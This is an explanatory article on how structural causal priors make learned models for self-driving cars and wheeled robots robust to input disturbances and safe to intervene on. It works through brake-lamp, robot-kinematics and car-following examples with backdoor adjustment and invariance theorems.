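# Structural priors and robustness in causal models for autonomous driving and robot control

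## What is a structural prior, and what does it mean for a causal model to be robust?

A structural prior is an assumption about which variables in a system can affect which others, or what form those effects take. An engineer builds it into a model instead of having the model learn it from data. Engineers use structural priors in learned models for self-driving cars and robots because they want the outputs to stay stable when the inputs are disturbed, and want to be able to predict the effect of changing one part of the model.

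*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives a well-known example of what can go wrong without such assumptions. In an imaginary car, a neural network learns from camera images to reproduce what a human driver did. The images show the road and also the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver presses the brake. Braking usually lasts longer than one camera frame, so in the recordings the driver is nearly always braking when the lamp is lit, and the network can score well by braking when the lamp is on. When the network drives, no human presses the brake to light the lamp first, so the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. A second network of the same design, trained on the same images with the dashboard blacked out, drives well. The paper reproduces the effect in simulated control tasks, and *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual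 Imitation* (2026) still calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

The black patch over the dashboard is a structural prior because it encodes the assumption that nothing on the dashboard may affect the decision to brake. This prior is crude, since the patch also hides the speedometer.

### Graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable. In the notation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's *From statistical to causal learning* (2022), each has the form

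Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ are the parents, or direct causes, of Xᵢ, Uᵢ is noise the model leaves unexplained, and fᵢ is the mechanism that produces Xᵢ. The sign := means that the equation runs only from causes to effect. Pressing the brake lights the lamp, and rearranging the equation doesn't make the lamp a cause of braking. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect gives the causal graph, which for the car runs from hazard to brake to lamp. Most work also assumes that the graph has no loops and that the noise terms are independent of each other.

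An intervention changes a variable or its mechanism from outside and leaves the other mechanisms alone. Conditioning instead selects the cases where the variable happened to have a certain value. Suppose the driver brakes 10% of the time and the lamp is lit exactly when the driver brakes. Then p(brake | lamp on) = 1. If a mechanic wires the lamp permanently on, the driver still brakes 10% of the time, so p(brake | do(lamp on)) = 0.1, where "do" marks a value that someone has set. The imitating network learned the conditional probability, but it needed the interventional one.

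A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, which deletes every arrow pointing into it in the causal graph. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a lawn sprinkler whose running time normally depends on the season. Once the farmer turns it on by hand, the season no longer affects it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) defines a more general kind of intervention as a controlled shift in a variable's conditional distribution. Such an intervention replaces one mechanism with another and may keep some of the arrows. A worn brake pad is an example, because the pedal still slows the car, but less.

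### A wheeled robot

Take a small robot on a flat floor with position x and y, heading θ, and two commands: forward speed v and turning rate ω. ROS 2's *Wheeled Mobile Robot Kinematics*, part of the documentation of a widely used robot software framework, gives the rates of change of the three state variables. Over a short time step Δ they become update rules, with a prime for the next moment:

x′ := x + Δ · v · cos θ

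y′ := y + Δ · v · sin θ

θ′ := θ + Δ · ω

A full structural causal model adds a noise term to each equation to account for bumps and small slips. The graph has five nodes for the present (x, y, θ, v, ω) and three for the next moment (x′, y′, θ′). Arrows run into x′ from x, θ and v; into y′ from y, θ and v; and into θ′ from θ and ω. The graph therefore has eight of fifteen possible arrows. This count depends on the choice of variables. If the model predicts the changes in x, y and θ instead of their new values, the arrows from x to x′, y to y′ and θ to θ′ disappear, and five remain.

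A missing arrow rules out a direct effect, but not an indirect one. For example, if the robot starts out facing along the x axis, moving at 1 metre per second and turning at 0.5 radians per second, then after one step of Δ = 0.1 seconds it has moved 10 centimetres forward and y has not changed. After two steps, y has grown by about 5 millimetres, because the turn changed the heading θ during the first step and θ sets the direction of motion in the second. The turning rate therefore affects y indirectly, through θ.

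Even the direct independence is an approximation. A real robot turns while it moves, so it follows an arc and drifts about 2.5 millimetres sideways during that first step. This is why *RPE unicycle kinematics and control*, a set of course notes with the same update rules, requires a sufficiently small step. With a long step, the model needs arrows from ω to x′ and y′.

### Kinds of structural prior

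Omitting the arrow from ω to x′ means assuming that ω does not directly affect x′, so the derivative of x′ with respect to ω is zero in every state. *Dynamic Sparsity* (Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such absent arrows are by computing the derivatives of the true simulator dynamics in eight standard robot-learning tasks. Four tasks had no derivatives that stayed at zero throughout. In the other four, between 5 and 19 per cent of the derivatives linking one state variable to another stayed at zero. In all eight, every command influenced every state variable at some point. Many more derivatives were zero only part of the time. For example, a robot finger has no effect on an object until it touches it, so a model without that arrow is right in most time steps but wrong during contact. Experts can also specify influences that must exist. *Linear Causal Discovery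 with Interventional Constraints* (2025) lists required arrows and required paths, where a required path means that one variable influences another by some route that nobody has to specify.

Time order provides one structural prior, since nothing affects its own past. *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) formalises this by sorting variables into tiers and forbidding arrows from a later tier to an earlier one. For robots, *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (Murillo-González, Xu and Liu, 2025) also forbids arrows between variables at the same moment. The wheeled robot's fifteen permitted arrows allow 2¹⁵, or 32,768, graphs, compared with about 780 billion loop-free graphs on eight nodes. The extra assumption is less safe than time order itself, because two quantities can affect each other within one time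 step of the model.

**Separate mechanisms.** Under what Schölkopf and von Kügelgen call the principle of independent causal mechanisms, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the rest. Learned models often apply this principle by using a separate small network for each predicted variable, so that engineers can retrain the network that predicts heading after a tyre change without changing the ones that predict position.

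**Known physics.** This kind of prior constrains the form of a mechanism as well as its inputs. The engineer writes v · cos θ into the model and fits only a slip factor. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) surveys a much wider range of physics priors, from equations of motion and conservation of energy to friction laws and the requirement that a matrix of masses and inertias be positive definite. It also notes that a strong prior can leave a model unable to represent behaviour that departs from the assumed law.

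**Assumed confounders.** A confounder is a common cause of an input and an output, and it makes them move together even where neither affects the other. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the road hazard in the brake-lamp case this way, as a hidden cause behind both the braking and the lamp. For the robot, imagine a steep ramp (s) on which the operator slows down and the wheels also slip. Records would then make low speed look worse at producing motion than it is. If the data include the slope, backdoor adjustment removes the distortion:

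p(x′ | do(v)) = Σₛ p(s) · p(x′ | v, s)

The sum weights each slope by how often it occurs overall. Plain conditioning would weight it by how often it occurs at that speed, p(s | v), which would give ramps too much weight at low speeds. Leaving confounders out of the graph is also a prior, and a strong one. Kaddour and colleagues warn that researchers often cannot test such assumptions with the data they have.

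Some of these assumptions are hard constraints that the model cannot violate, and others are preferences that enough data can outweigh. Time order is almost always a hard constraint. Absent arrows can be either. A mask that sets the forbidden connections to zero is a hard constraint, and *Transforming Causality* (2025) applies such masks in every layer, during training and in use. A training penalty on the number of arrows is a preference, as is the expert's rough graph in *A Knowledge-Informed Pretrained Model for Causal Discovery* (2026), which guides the search without forcing any particular arrow. Physical laws can also be imposed either way. Piccinini and colleagues point out that a law in the network's architecture stays active in use, whereas a law in the training loss acts only during training. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics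 Learning* (2025) concludes that penalties do not guarantee physically consistent predictions after training. Separate networks keep the parameters separate, but do not ensure that the real mechanisms are separate. An assumed confounder behaves like a hard constraint because it determines which formula the engineer uses, and fitting the model does not change that choice.

A hard constraint is the better choice when it is true. When it is false, more data will not correct it.

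### Four things "robust" can mean

The word covers at least four different disturbances, and a model can withstand one and fail at another.

| Disturbance | Wheeled robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted irrelevant input | The turning-rate reading fails while the model predicts x′ | The dashboard lamp flickers |
| Corrupted true cause | The speed reading freezes while the model predicts x′ | Glare hides the pedestrian |
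| Shift in how often situations occur | A robot that learned in straight aisles moves to a cluttered workshop | The car meets more night traffic than its training data held |
| Mechanism shift | On ice the robot turns half as fast as the command | On ice the same pedal pressure gives a longer stop |

The benefit of structure is clearest when an input is irrelevant to the output being predicted. The equation for x′ does not contain the turning rate ω, so the predicted x′ stays the same whatever the reading of ω is. A faulty reading still makes the predicted θ′ wrong, because θ′ depends on ω.

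A causal graph can keep a faulty input from affecting unrelated predictions, but it can't correct the predictions that depend on that input. If a robot slows to 0.5 metres per second while its speed reading sticks at 1, the predicted position moves 5 centimetres too far every tenth of a second. The heading prediction stays correct because the graph has no arrow from speed to heading. Murillo-González and colleagues give this containment as a main reason to expect structured models to be robust. Recovering the true speed takes a second sensor or an estimate from past motion.

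When only the frequency of situations changes, the equations still hold. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen illustrate this with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different numbers of stations at each altitude, but altitude lowers temperature through much the same physics in both. A model that predicts temperature from altitude should therefore carry over, while one that predicts altitude from temperature should not. A learned mechanism carries over only if its training data included enough of the newly common situations to fit it there.

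On ice, the robot's third equation becomes θ′ := θ + Δ · 0.5 · ω, and a model that keeps its old prediction will be consistently wrong. Robustness here has to mean detecting the change and updating the right equation. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents such shifts as interventions on a causal model, so that a planner can keep estimating which version of the world it is in. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen add the hypothesis that small changes in the world usually alter only a few mechanisms. If so, the robot can relearn only the turning equation and keep the others. The distinction between the last two rows of the table depends on what the model includes. Ice is an uncommon value of friction if friction is one of the model's variables, and a new mechanism otherwise.

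### Stable and intervenable

A model is stable with respect to a stated class of disturbances if its output stays close to its earlier output when one of them occurs. It is intervenable if someone can change one variable or mechanism in it and the predicted consequences match those in the real system.

A network that always outputs "the robot will stay where it is" is perfectly stable, because noise, a frozen sensor or a stray object cannot change its output. It is useless for planning, because it gives the same output for every speed command. The three exact equations correctly predict the effect of setting any speed or heading, but they are sensitive to input errors. A heading error of 0.1 radians puts the robot's predicted position about a metre off to the side after ten metres of travel.

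A model can also predict well without being intervenable. Suppose the operators in the recordings always slow down to turn. A model could then infer much of the turn from the low speed and do well on the recordings, but fail when a planner uses it to predict a fast turn. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned models that predict how an environment will evolve, makes the more general point that an internal state sufficient for forecasting may still be unfit for "what if" questions unless it splits into parts that can be changed separately.

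### Two meanings of "causal"

Some robotics papers use "causal" only to mean that a network's output at a given moment may depend on earlier inputs but not on later ones. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way for a video-and-action model that masks its attention so that past predictions cannot draw on future chunks of video. *WhatIf* (2026), also on robot manipulation, uses nearly the same phrase, "causal world model", for a model whose predictions come from mechanisms under intervention.

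*Vid2World* (2025) distinguishes two senses of causality, temporal and interventional, and suggests that feeding a video model the robot's actions implicitly moves it towards the second. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly says that prediction from actions "begins to approximate" the dynamics under intervention. The approximation fails when the person who chose the recorded actions was reacting to something the model cannot see, because the actions then carry information about that hidden factor as well as having their own effects.

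Preventing a network from using future frames is a structural prior about time order, and it is worth having in any controller that runs in real time. It would not have stopped the car's network from relying on the brake lamp, because the lamp was already lit in earlier frames, which the network could still use.

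## Why should structure keep outputs stable when inputs are disturbed?

There are five arguments for expecting structure to make a model stable. They start from different premises, and none covers every kind of input disturbance.

### A missing arrow gives a zero derivative

For the wheeled robot, the derivative ∂x′/∂ω is zero only because the model computes x′ without using ω. It stays zero even if ω affects x′ in the real world, but then the model's output is wrong, though just as steady.

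The premise is harder to check for a neural network than for a written equation, because the network's hidden units mix their inputs. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*, multiply each layer's weights by a mask of zeros and ones. Each entry in the product of these masks is the number of routes through the network from one input to one output. The network respects the graph if that number is zero wherever the graph has no arrow. In a one-layer network for the robot, a hidden unit that receives θ and v may feed x′ and y′ but not θ′, because speed is not a parent of heading. A unit that receives only θ may feed all three. Many sets of masks fit the same graph, and finding the set that keeps the most connections is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases. Chen and colleagues use a greedy heuristic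 that handles thousands of variables almost instantly.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (2020) works in the opposite direction and extracts a graph from a trained network. For common activation functions, the product of the absolute weight matrices gives an upper bound on how strongly each output can respond to each input. The method omits an arrow when this bound is below a threshold. Because the bound can be small without being zero, the network may still respond weakly to an input whose arrow was omitted.

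### Disturbances follow directed paths

A planner applies the model repeatedly, feeding each prediction into the next step. By the chain rule, the effect of an initial error in one variable on a later prediction of another is a sum over all the routes between them, where each route contributes the product of the derivatives along it. If no directed path leads from the first variable to the second, every product contains a zero, so the effect is zero.

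Suppose the robot faces along the x axis and drives at 1 metre per second, with a time step of 0.1 seconds. The derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one are:

| | x | y | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x′** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **y′** | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **θ′** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raising this matrix to the twentieth power changes only one entry, from 0.1 to 2. A heading error of 0.1 radians therefore moves the predicted y by about 0.2 metres after 20 steps. The bottom row stays the same, so an error in x never alters the predicted heading.

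The zeros in the bottom row come from missing arrows, so they hold at every heading and for errors of any size. The zero in the top right corner holds only because the robot faces exactly along the x axis, where a very slight turn barely changes forward progress. Even there, the 0.1-radian error shortens the predicted x by about a centimetre over the 20 steps.

A network without masks has no such guarantee. Training might leave it with a response of 0.001 radians of heading per metre of x, which is too small to notice in the test error. If a positioning fault then put x off by five metres, the predicted heading would drift by 0.005 radians per step and be off by 0.1 radians after 20 steps.

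The path argument applies to the whole system, including the controller. The calculation above assumes that the commands stay the same, but a controller that steers by the position reading adds an arrow from x to ω, so an error in x can reach the heading through the command.

### Why keep the parents?

Deleting arrows from a causal graph makes any model's outputs less sensitive to disturbed inputs, even if the arrows come from things that matter. The zero-derivative argument therefore doesn't explain why a model should ignore the brake lamp rather than the pedestrian. That explanation comes from an older argument in economics.

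The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo used a car to explain why some relations survive changes that break others, in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Speed tests on a flat, dry road might yield an accurate formula linking the position of the gas pedal to the car's top speed. A driver could use the formula to hold a chosen speed, but it might fail if any working part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because each describes one part of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others. Haavelmo called relations like these autonomous, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. The more possible changes a relation survives, the more autonomous it is. A relation derived by combining several others is usually less autonomous than each of them, and never more so.

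The imitating network's braking rule is a combined relation of this kind. A simplified version of the brake-lamp case has three variables, each measured from its average:

X₁ := U₁ (hazard)

Y := X₁ + U_Y (braking)

X₂ := Y + U₂ (brightness of the lamp)

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. A rule that predicts Y from X₁ alone relies only on the driver's behaviour, while a rule that also uses X₂ relies on the lamp's wiring as well.

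In general, the distribution of an outcome Y given all its parents stays the same under interventions on other variables. Given its parents' values, Y varies only through its own noise term, and an intervention elsewhere changes neither that noise nor the mechanism f_Y. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial. The result holds only if the disturbance neither acts directly on Y nor changes how Y responds to its parents, and if the noise in Y is independent of those parents.

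*Towards Realistic Models of Change* applies the same assumption to time: each variable's function must stay fixed from one step to the next. Without this, the robot could not use one update rule for all 20 steps of its prediction. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) adds that invariance always holds relative to some set of changes. It mentions a debate in economics over how much invariance can help predict the effects of a new policy, given that people can adapt their behaviour to it. Pedestrians could also adapt their behaviour if they learned that automated cars always yield.

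Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reversed Haavelmo's reasoning from causes to invariance by using invariance to identify causes. Their method takes data recorded under several different conditions, called environments. For every subset of the inputs, it tests whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments. It keeps only the inputs that belong to every subset that passes. With tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability that the result includes anything other than a direct cause of Y is at most 5 per cent. This guarantee requires that the environments do not change the mechanism that determines Y, and Peters and colleagues note that the invariance can fail if some direct causes are missing from the data.

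In the braking example, suppose the second environment has more varied hazards, so that X₁ has variance 4 instead of 1. With enough data, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} both pass, and the method returns the hazard, the only input they share. If a stuck lamp is the only difference between the environments, the overall distribution of braking is the same in both, so the empty set passes as well as {X₁}. These sets share no inputs, so the method returns nothing. It avoids wrongly naming the lamp as a cause, but it also fails to find the hazard. An engineer who imposes the graph as a structural prior assumes the causes instead of searching for them.

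### The smallest worst-case error

While the lamp works, the best predictor of braking from both inputs is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Using X₁ alone, without the lamp, doubles the mean squared error to 1, the variance of U_Y. If the lamp sticks at 4, the predictor that uses both inputs is off by 0.5X₁ + U_Y − 2. Its mean squared error rises to 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25, while that of X₁ alone is still 1.

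| State of the lamp | Error of 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | Error of X₁ alone |
|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reads 1 too high | 0.75 | 1 |
| Sticks at its average, 0 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Reads 4 too high | 4.5 | 1 |
| Sticks at 4 | 5.25 | 1 |

A minimax predictor has the smallest possible worst-case error over a stated set of conditions. A stuck lamp carries no information about braking, so no predictor can have an error below 1 while the lamp is stuck. X₁ alone has an error of exactly 1 in every row, so it is minimax if the set of conditions includes a stuck lamp.

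Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a general result of this type in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They take a set of inputs S for which the distribution of Y given S is the same in all training environments, and assume it will also be the same in the new environment. The parents of Y are one such set. The average of Y given S then has the smallest worst-case squared error of any predictor across all new environments that meet the assumption. This assumption is strong, and they point out that it cannot be tested on the training data.

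Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, ask how varied the disturbances have to be, and they allow for hidden confounders. They write the outcome as Y = f(X) + ξ. Here f(X) is the causal effect of the inputs, and ξ contains everything else that affects Y, including hidden causes, with an average of zero. For any rival predictor g,

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2E[ξ · (f(X) − g(X))]

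The error of f is Var(ξ). Only the last term can be negative, so g can have a lower error than f only if its inputs carry information about ξ. The lamp's brightness does, because the driver's noise U_Y affects it. For the predictor that uses both inputs, the three terms sum to 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 while the lamp works, and to 4.25 + 1 + 0 = 5.25 when it is stuck at 4.

Christiansen and colleagues call an intervention confounding-removing if it makes the inputs independent of the hidden causes, which sets the last term to zero. They prove that f is a minimax solution if the permitted interventions include at least one confounding-removing intervention. For linear models, it is also enough that the interventions can vary the inputs without limit in every direction. In both cases, the interventions must leave Y's own mechanism unchanged.

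Neither condition holds if the lamp keeps working but can misread by up to 1 in either direction. The linear predictor with the smallest worst-case error is then ⅔X₁ + ⅓X₂, with a worst error of about 0.67, compared with 1 for the hazard alone. But if the lamp reads 4 too high, this predictor's error rises to 2.33. Christiansen and colleagues prove that a minimax predictor for one set of interventions does at least as well as f within that set, but can do worse than f outside it. An engineer who can put a firm limit on the possible faults may therefore gain by using a spurious input, but without such a limit the causal predictor is safer.

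The minimax standard also ignores how often a fault occurs. If the lamp sticks at 4 less than about 10.5 per cent of the time and otherwise works, the predictor that uses it has the lower average error. That is a poor reason to use it in a car, where slightly more accurate braking on most days does not make up for a failure to brake. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues have a result about average error when an input, like the lamp, is an effect of Y. If the strength of that effect varies randomly around zero between environments, a predictor that pools all the inputs has a higher average error in new environments than one that uses only the invariant inputs. If the strength varies around some other value, the same is true once the variation is large enough.

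All of these theorems concern the true f, which a model still has to learn. Christiansen and colleagues require that the training data determine f over the range of inputs in that data. If a disturbance pushes the inputs beyond that range, their result needs a further assumption about how f continues. A correct graph gives no information about how hard to brake for a hazard twice as severe as any in the recordings.

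A stable predictor can use more than the parents of Y. If nothing can disturb the lamp, there is no reason to ignore it. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) compares sets of stable inputs and finds that using all the stable inputs does not always give the smallest worst-case error. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) studies one set, the stable blanket, which contains the parents, the effects of Y that the permitted interventions cannot reach directly or indirectly, and the other causes of those effects. In every permitted environment, the best predictor from the stable blanket has an error no higher than that of the best predictor from the parents alone. It also minimizes the worst-case error under further conditions, which require strong interventions on the effects of Y that the blanket excludes.

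Kühne and colleagues tested these ideas on a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which a coloured source shines on sensors at three positions. The task was to predict a yes-or-no quantity computed from the first infrared sensor, while an opponent manipulated the sensors at the third position to lower the prediction. When the opponent had many options, the predictor that used all the inputs did worst. In the graph they first considered, the stable blanket contained only the colour settings, but adding the sensors at the second position lowered the error. Kühne and colleagues suspect that the graph left out a hidden common cause, such as background light. A method that used data from three environments and no graph chose the set that included the second-position sensors. The experiment supports excluding inputs that someone can manipulate, but it also shows that relying on a plausible graph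 can exclude useful inputs.

A camera supplies pixels rather than a number for the hazard. In *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) first consider variables that the model can observe directly. They show that f is the only minimax solution if interventions can set all the inputs to any values, because the inputs can then be set to a point where a rival predictor disagrees with f. They then consider data, such as images, that determine the variables without listing them. The overall mapping from data to prediction is still unique, but it can be split in many ways into a part that extracts variables and a part that predicts from them. A network could therefore brake reliably without any internal quantity that corresponds to the hazard.

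### Fewer connections to estimate

In simulations with a nonlinear model, Kühne and colleagues found that the error of the parent-based predictor rose slightly as the interventions grew stronger, partly because they moved the inputs to values where the fitted function was inaccurate. More training data made the error steadier. Structure can also help, because a model with fewer permitted connections has fewer parameters to estimate.

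In ordinary linear regression with p weights, n examples and noise variance σ², estimating the weights adds roughly pσ²/n to the squared error when n is much larger than p. Predicting the robot's heading from only its two parents instead of all five inputs reduces p from 5 to 2. With 50 examples, this lowers the added error from 0.1σ² to 0.04σ².

The reduction is much larger for flexible models. Suppose an engineer divides each input into ten ranges and estimates a separate prediction for every combination. Five inputs give 100,000 combinations, while the two parents of θ′ give 100. *Estimation-Prediction Tradeoff in Causal Probabilistic Temporal Graphs* (Rahman, 2026) describes the same growth for networks whose links appear and disappear over time. If a prediction depends on m past links, there are 2ᵐ possible histories to learn from, or 8 for three links and more than a million for twenty.

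Fewer weights also limit the damage from a failed sensor. In a small dataset, an irrelevant input will correlate with the output by chance, and an unrestricted model will give it some weight. With 50 examples and an input of variance 1, that weight is typically about 0.14σ. If the sensor fails and reads ten standard deviations from its average, the prediction moves by about 1.4σ. With 5,000 examples, the same failure moves it by only 0.14σ. The advantage of structure therefore shrinks as the dataset grows, and Chen and colleagues also describe the benefits as greatest with small datasets.

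However, more data does not solve the brake-lamp problem, because the lamp does predict braking in the recordings. A larger dataset only brings the lamp's estimated weight closer to 0.5. Estimating fewer parameters protects against chance correlations, but the lamp's correlation with braking is real and disappears only when the lamp fails.

The content of the data matters as well as the amount. Rahman shows that, in a common type of model for yes-or-no outcomes, the weights can be estimated most accurately when outcomes are hardest to predict. If a driver almost never brakes on an empty motorway, a model can predict the next moment very well and still learn little about what makes the driver brake. Low prediction error on routine driving is therefore weak evidence that the model has the right weights.

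### Which disturbances do the arguments cover?

| Disturbance | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted irrelevant input | Complete if no path leads from the input to the output. The minimax result supports removing a spurious input such as the lamp | Removing it can raise the error in normal operation |
| Corrupted true cause | Missing paths keep the error away from unrelated outputs | Outputs that depend on the cause are still wrong |
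| Shift in how often situations occur | The distribution of the output given its parents still holds, and having fewer parameters helps where data are scarce | The average error can change, and new situations may lie outside the training range |
| Mechanism shift | Predictions from the parents survive changes in other mechanisms | A change in the output's own mechanism makes the old prediction wrong |

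The invariance argument does not cover corrupted readings of a true cause, because a sensor reading is not the cause. The robot's real speed is a parent of its next position, and the sensor reading is an effect of that speed. When the sensor freezes, the relation between real speed and movement still holds, but the model no longer receives the real speed. The case for ignoring the lamp in the braking example also depends on an accurate reading of the hazard.

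When only the frequency of situations changes, the error can grow even though the relation still holds. Suppose a driver brakes more erratically as the hazard X₁ increases, so that braking is Y := X₁ + X₁ · U_Y. If the variance of the hazard rises from 1 to 4, the best predictor is still X₁, but its mean squared error rises from 1 to 4. Kühne and colleagues show that the error of predictions from the parents stays constant if the noise is added to the parents' effect and does not depend on the parents.

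On ice, the robot turns half as fast as commanded. Its equations for x′ and y′ remain correct, but both take the heading as an input. If the robot starts along the x axis at 1 metre per second and is told to turn at 0.5 radians per second, the old model predicts a y of 0.88 metres after 20 steps. The robot reaches 0.47 metres. The whole 41-centimetre error comes from the turning equation.

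## What makes a structured model safe to intervene on?

A planner changes variables on purpose, for example to predict what would happen if the car braked harder. The prediction is reliable only if the model computes the change correctly, learned its mechanisms from suitable data, and has variables that match real ones.

### Computing an intervention

Suppose another car cuts in front of the ego car (the car that the model controls) while driving 5 metres per second slower. Let G be the gap in metres just after the cut-in, B the ego car's braking in metres per second squared, and D the gap two seconds later. An invented model might be:

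G := 20 + U_G

B := 4 − 0.1 · G + U_B

D := G − 10 + 2 · B + U_D

The 10 is the distance the ego car would gain on the other car in two seconds without braking, and 2 · B is the distance that braking saves. U_D accounts for changes in the other driver's speed. All three noise terms average zero, so in ordinary driving the ego car brakes at 2 on average and ends up 14 metres behind.

To predict the effect of always braking at 4, the engineer deletes the arrow from G to B, replaces the second equation with B := 4, and runs the other two forward unchanged. Researchers call this graph surgery. The result is D = G − 2 + U_D, which averages 18 metres. Averaging D over the recordings in which the driver braked at 4 would give a lower figure, because drivers brake that hard mostly after close cut-ins.

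### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual question concerns what would have happened in one particular episode. Suppose a recording shows another car cutting in 12 metres ahead, the ego car braking at 2 m/s², and a gap of only 3 metres two seconds later. We could then ask how large that gap would have been if the ego car had braked at 4 m/s².

1. **Infer the noise.** The third equation gives 3 = 12 − 10 + 4 + U_D, so U_D = −3. The other driver must have slowed down, which used up 3 metres.
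2. **Intervene.** Replace the braking equation with B := 4.
3. **Predict.** Keep G = 12 and U_D = −3 and run the model forward: 12 − 10 + 8 − 3 = 7 metres.

Without the first step, the model would set U_D to its average of zero and predict 10 metres. That is a good forecast for 12-metre cut-ins in general, but it doesn't account for what this driver did.

*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that video models of driving make this mistake. The usual method gives the model the video up to some moment and a different action for the ego vehicle, but not the rest of the recording. The team used CARLA, a driving simulator, to create 186 cases and ran each one three times: as recorded, with the different action, and with that action but without the event, such as a car cutting in. They scored predictions from 0 (like the run without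 the event) to 1 (like the run with both the event and the different action). Two models, Vista and DrivingWorld, averaged 0.38 and 0.31 on one image-similarity measure. In one cut-in example, Vista removed the other car and DrivingWorld left it in its old lane.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the recorded pixels into the new camera position and used the same models to fill in only what the recording did not show. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Two worlds can look the same on video but differ behind a parked bus, so the first step usually gives a range of possible worlds. The experiment assumes that other road users do not react to the ego car's new action, so it covers only about one second.

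### Confounded recordings

So far the equations have been given, but an engineer who learns them from recordings has to separate the effect of an action from the reasons for it. For example, in 1,000 invented moments in which one car follows another, drivers of both the front and rear cars brake more on city streets than on motorways.

| Road | Lead car | Moments | Ego car slows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
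| City | Brakes | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| City | Does not brake | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Motorway | Brakes | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Motorway | Does not brake | 400 | 80 | 20% |

The ego car slows in 410 of the 500 moments when the lead car brakes (82%) and in 140 of the 500 when it does not (28%). The difference is 54 percentage points overall, but only 30 on each road separately.

Write R for the road, L for the lead car's braking and S for the ego car's slowing. The observed share is

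p(S | L) = Σᵣ p(r | L) · p(S | L, r)

When the lead car brakes, the road is a city street 80% of the time, so this gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Now suppose a test driver in the lead car brakes at moments chosen by a coin toss. The toss cuts the arrow from R to L, so braking no longer carries any information about the road, and p(r | L) becomes p(r), which is 0.5 for each road. The ego car's own mechanism, p(S | L, r), stays the same. The result is the same backdoor adjustment as for the robot on the ramp:

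p(S | do(L)) = Σᵣ p(r) · p(S | L, r)

| Lead car | Observed | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 82% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% |
| Does not brake | 28% | 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40% |
| Difference | 54 points | 30 points |

A traffic simulator built on the observed figures would make following cars react to braking almost twice as strongly as they really do.

The backdoor adjustment is named for paths like L ← R → S, which enter the cause, L, through an arrow pointing into it. The adjustment is valid if the chosen variables block every such path and none of them is an effect of L. The distance between the cars would be a bad choice because it shrinks when the lead car brakes, so holding it fixed would hide part of L's effect on S.

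### What the data must contain

The adjustment requires measuring every confounder, or something that blocks its path. School hours, for example, might affect both drivers. If they affect the lead driver only through the number of children near the road, recording that number is enough. But if rain also makes both drivers slow down and nobody recorded it, the 30-point figure is still wrong, and no one could tell from the table.

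The data must also contain every relevant action in every relevant situation, a condition statisticians call positivity or overlap. If lead cars in the city always braked, the second row of the table would be empty and its share would be 0 divided by 0.

An expert who always does the same thing in the same situation breaks this condition completely. In the cut-in example, suppose the driver follows B = 4 − 0.1 · G exactly, with no noise. Substituting this into the third equation gives

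D = 0.8 · G − 2 + U_D

This formula fits the recordings exactly as well as the true one, although braking has no effect in it. After a cut-in at 12 metres, both predict an average gap of 7.6 metres if the driver brakes as usual. If a planner evaluates not braking, the true formula predicts 2 metres, but this one still predicts 7.6. Known physics can distinguish the two formulas, because the distance that braking saves follows from the laws of motion. More recordings of the same driver cannot, and neither can a causal graph that merely permits an arrow from B to D.

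Variation in the driver's behaviour helps only if its cause is unrelated to the outcome. A driver who sometimes brakes late out of distraction provides a natural experiment, but if the driver brakes early because of something the cameras missed, what the driver saw is another confounder.

Real driving data falls well short of this condition. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta et al., 2025) reports that video models trained only on careful drivers tend to show safe driving even when the requested action is dangerous, and it adds simulator recordings with randomly chosen steering and speed. Random trials on a real robot are often too risky to run. Cannizzaro (2025), in *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, warns that they can cause irreversible failures and damage.

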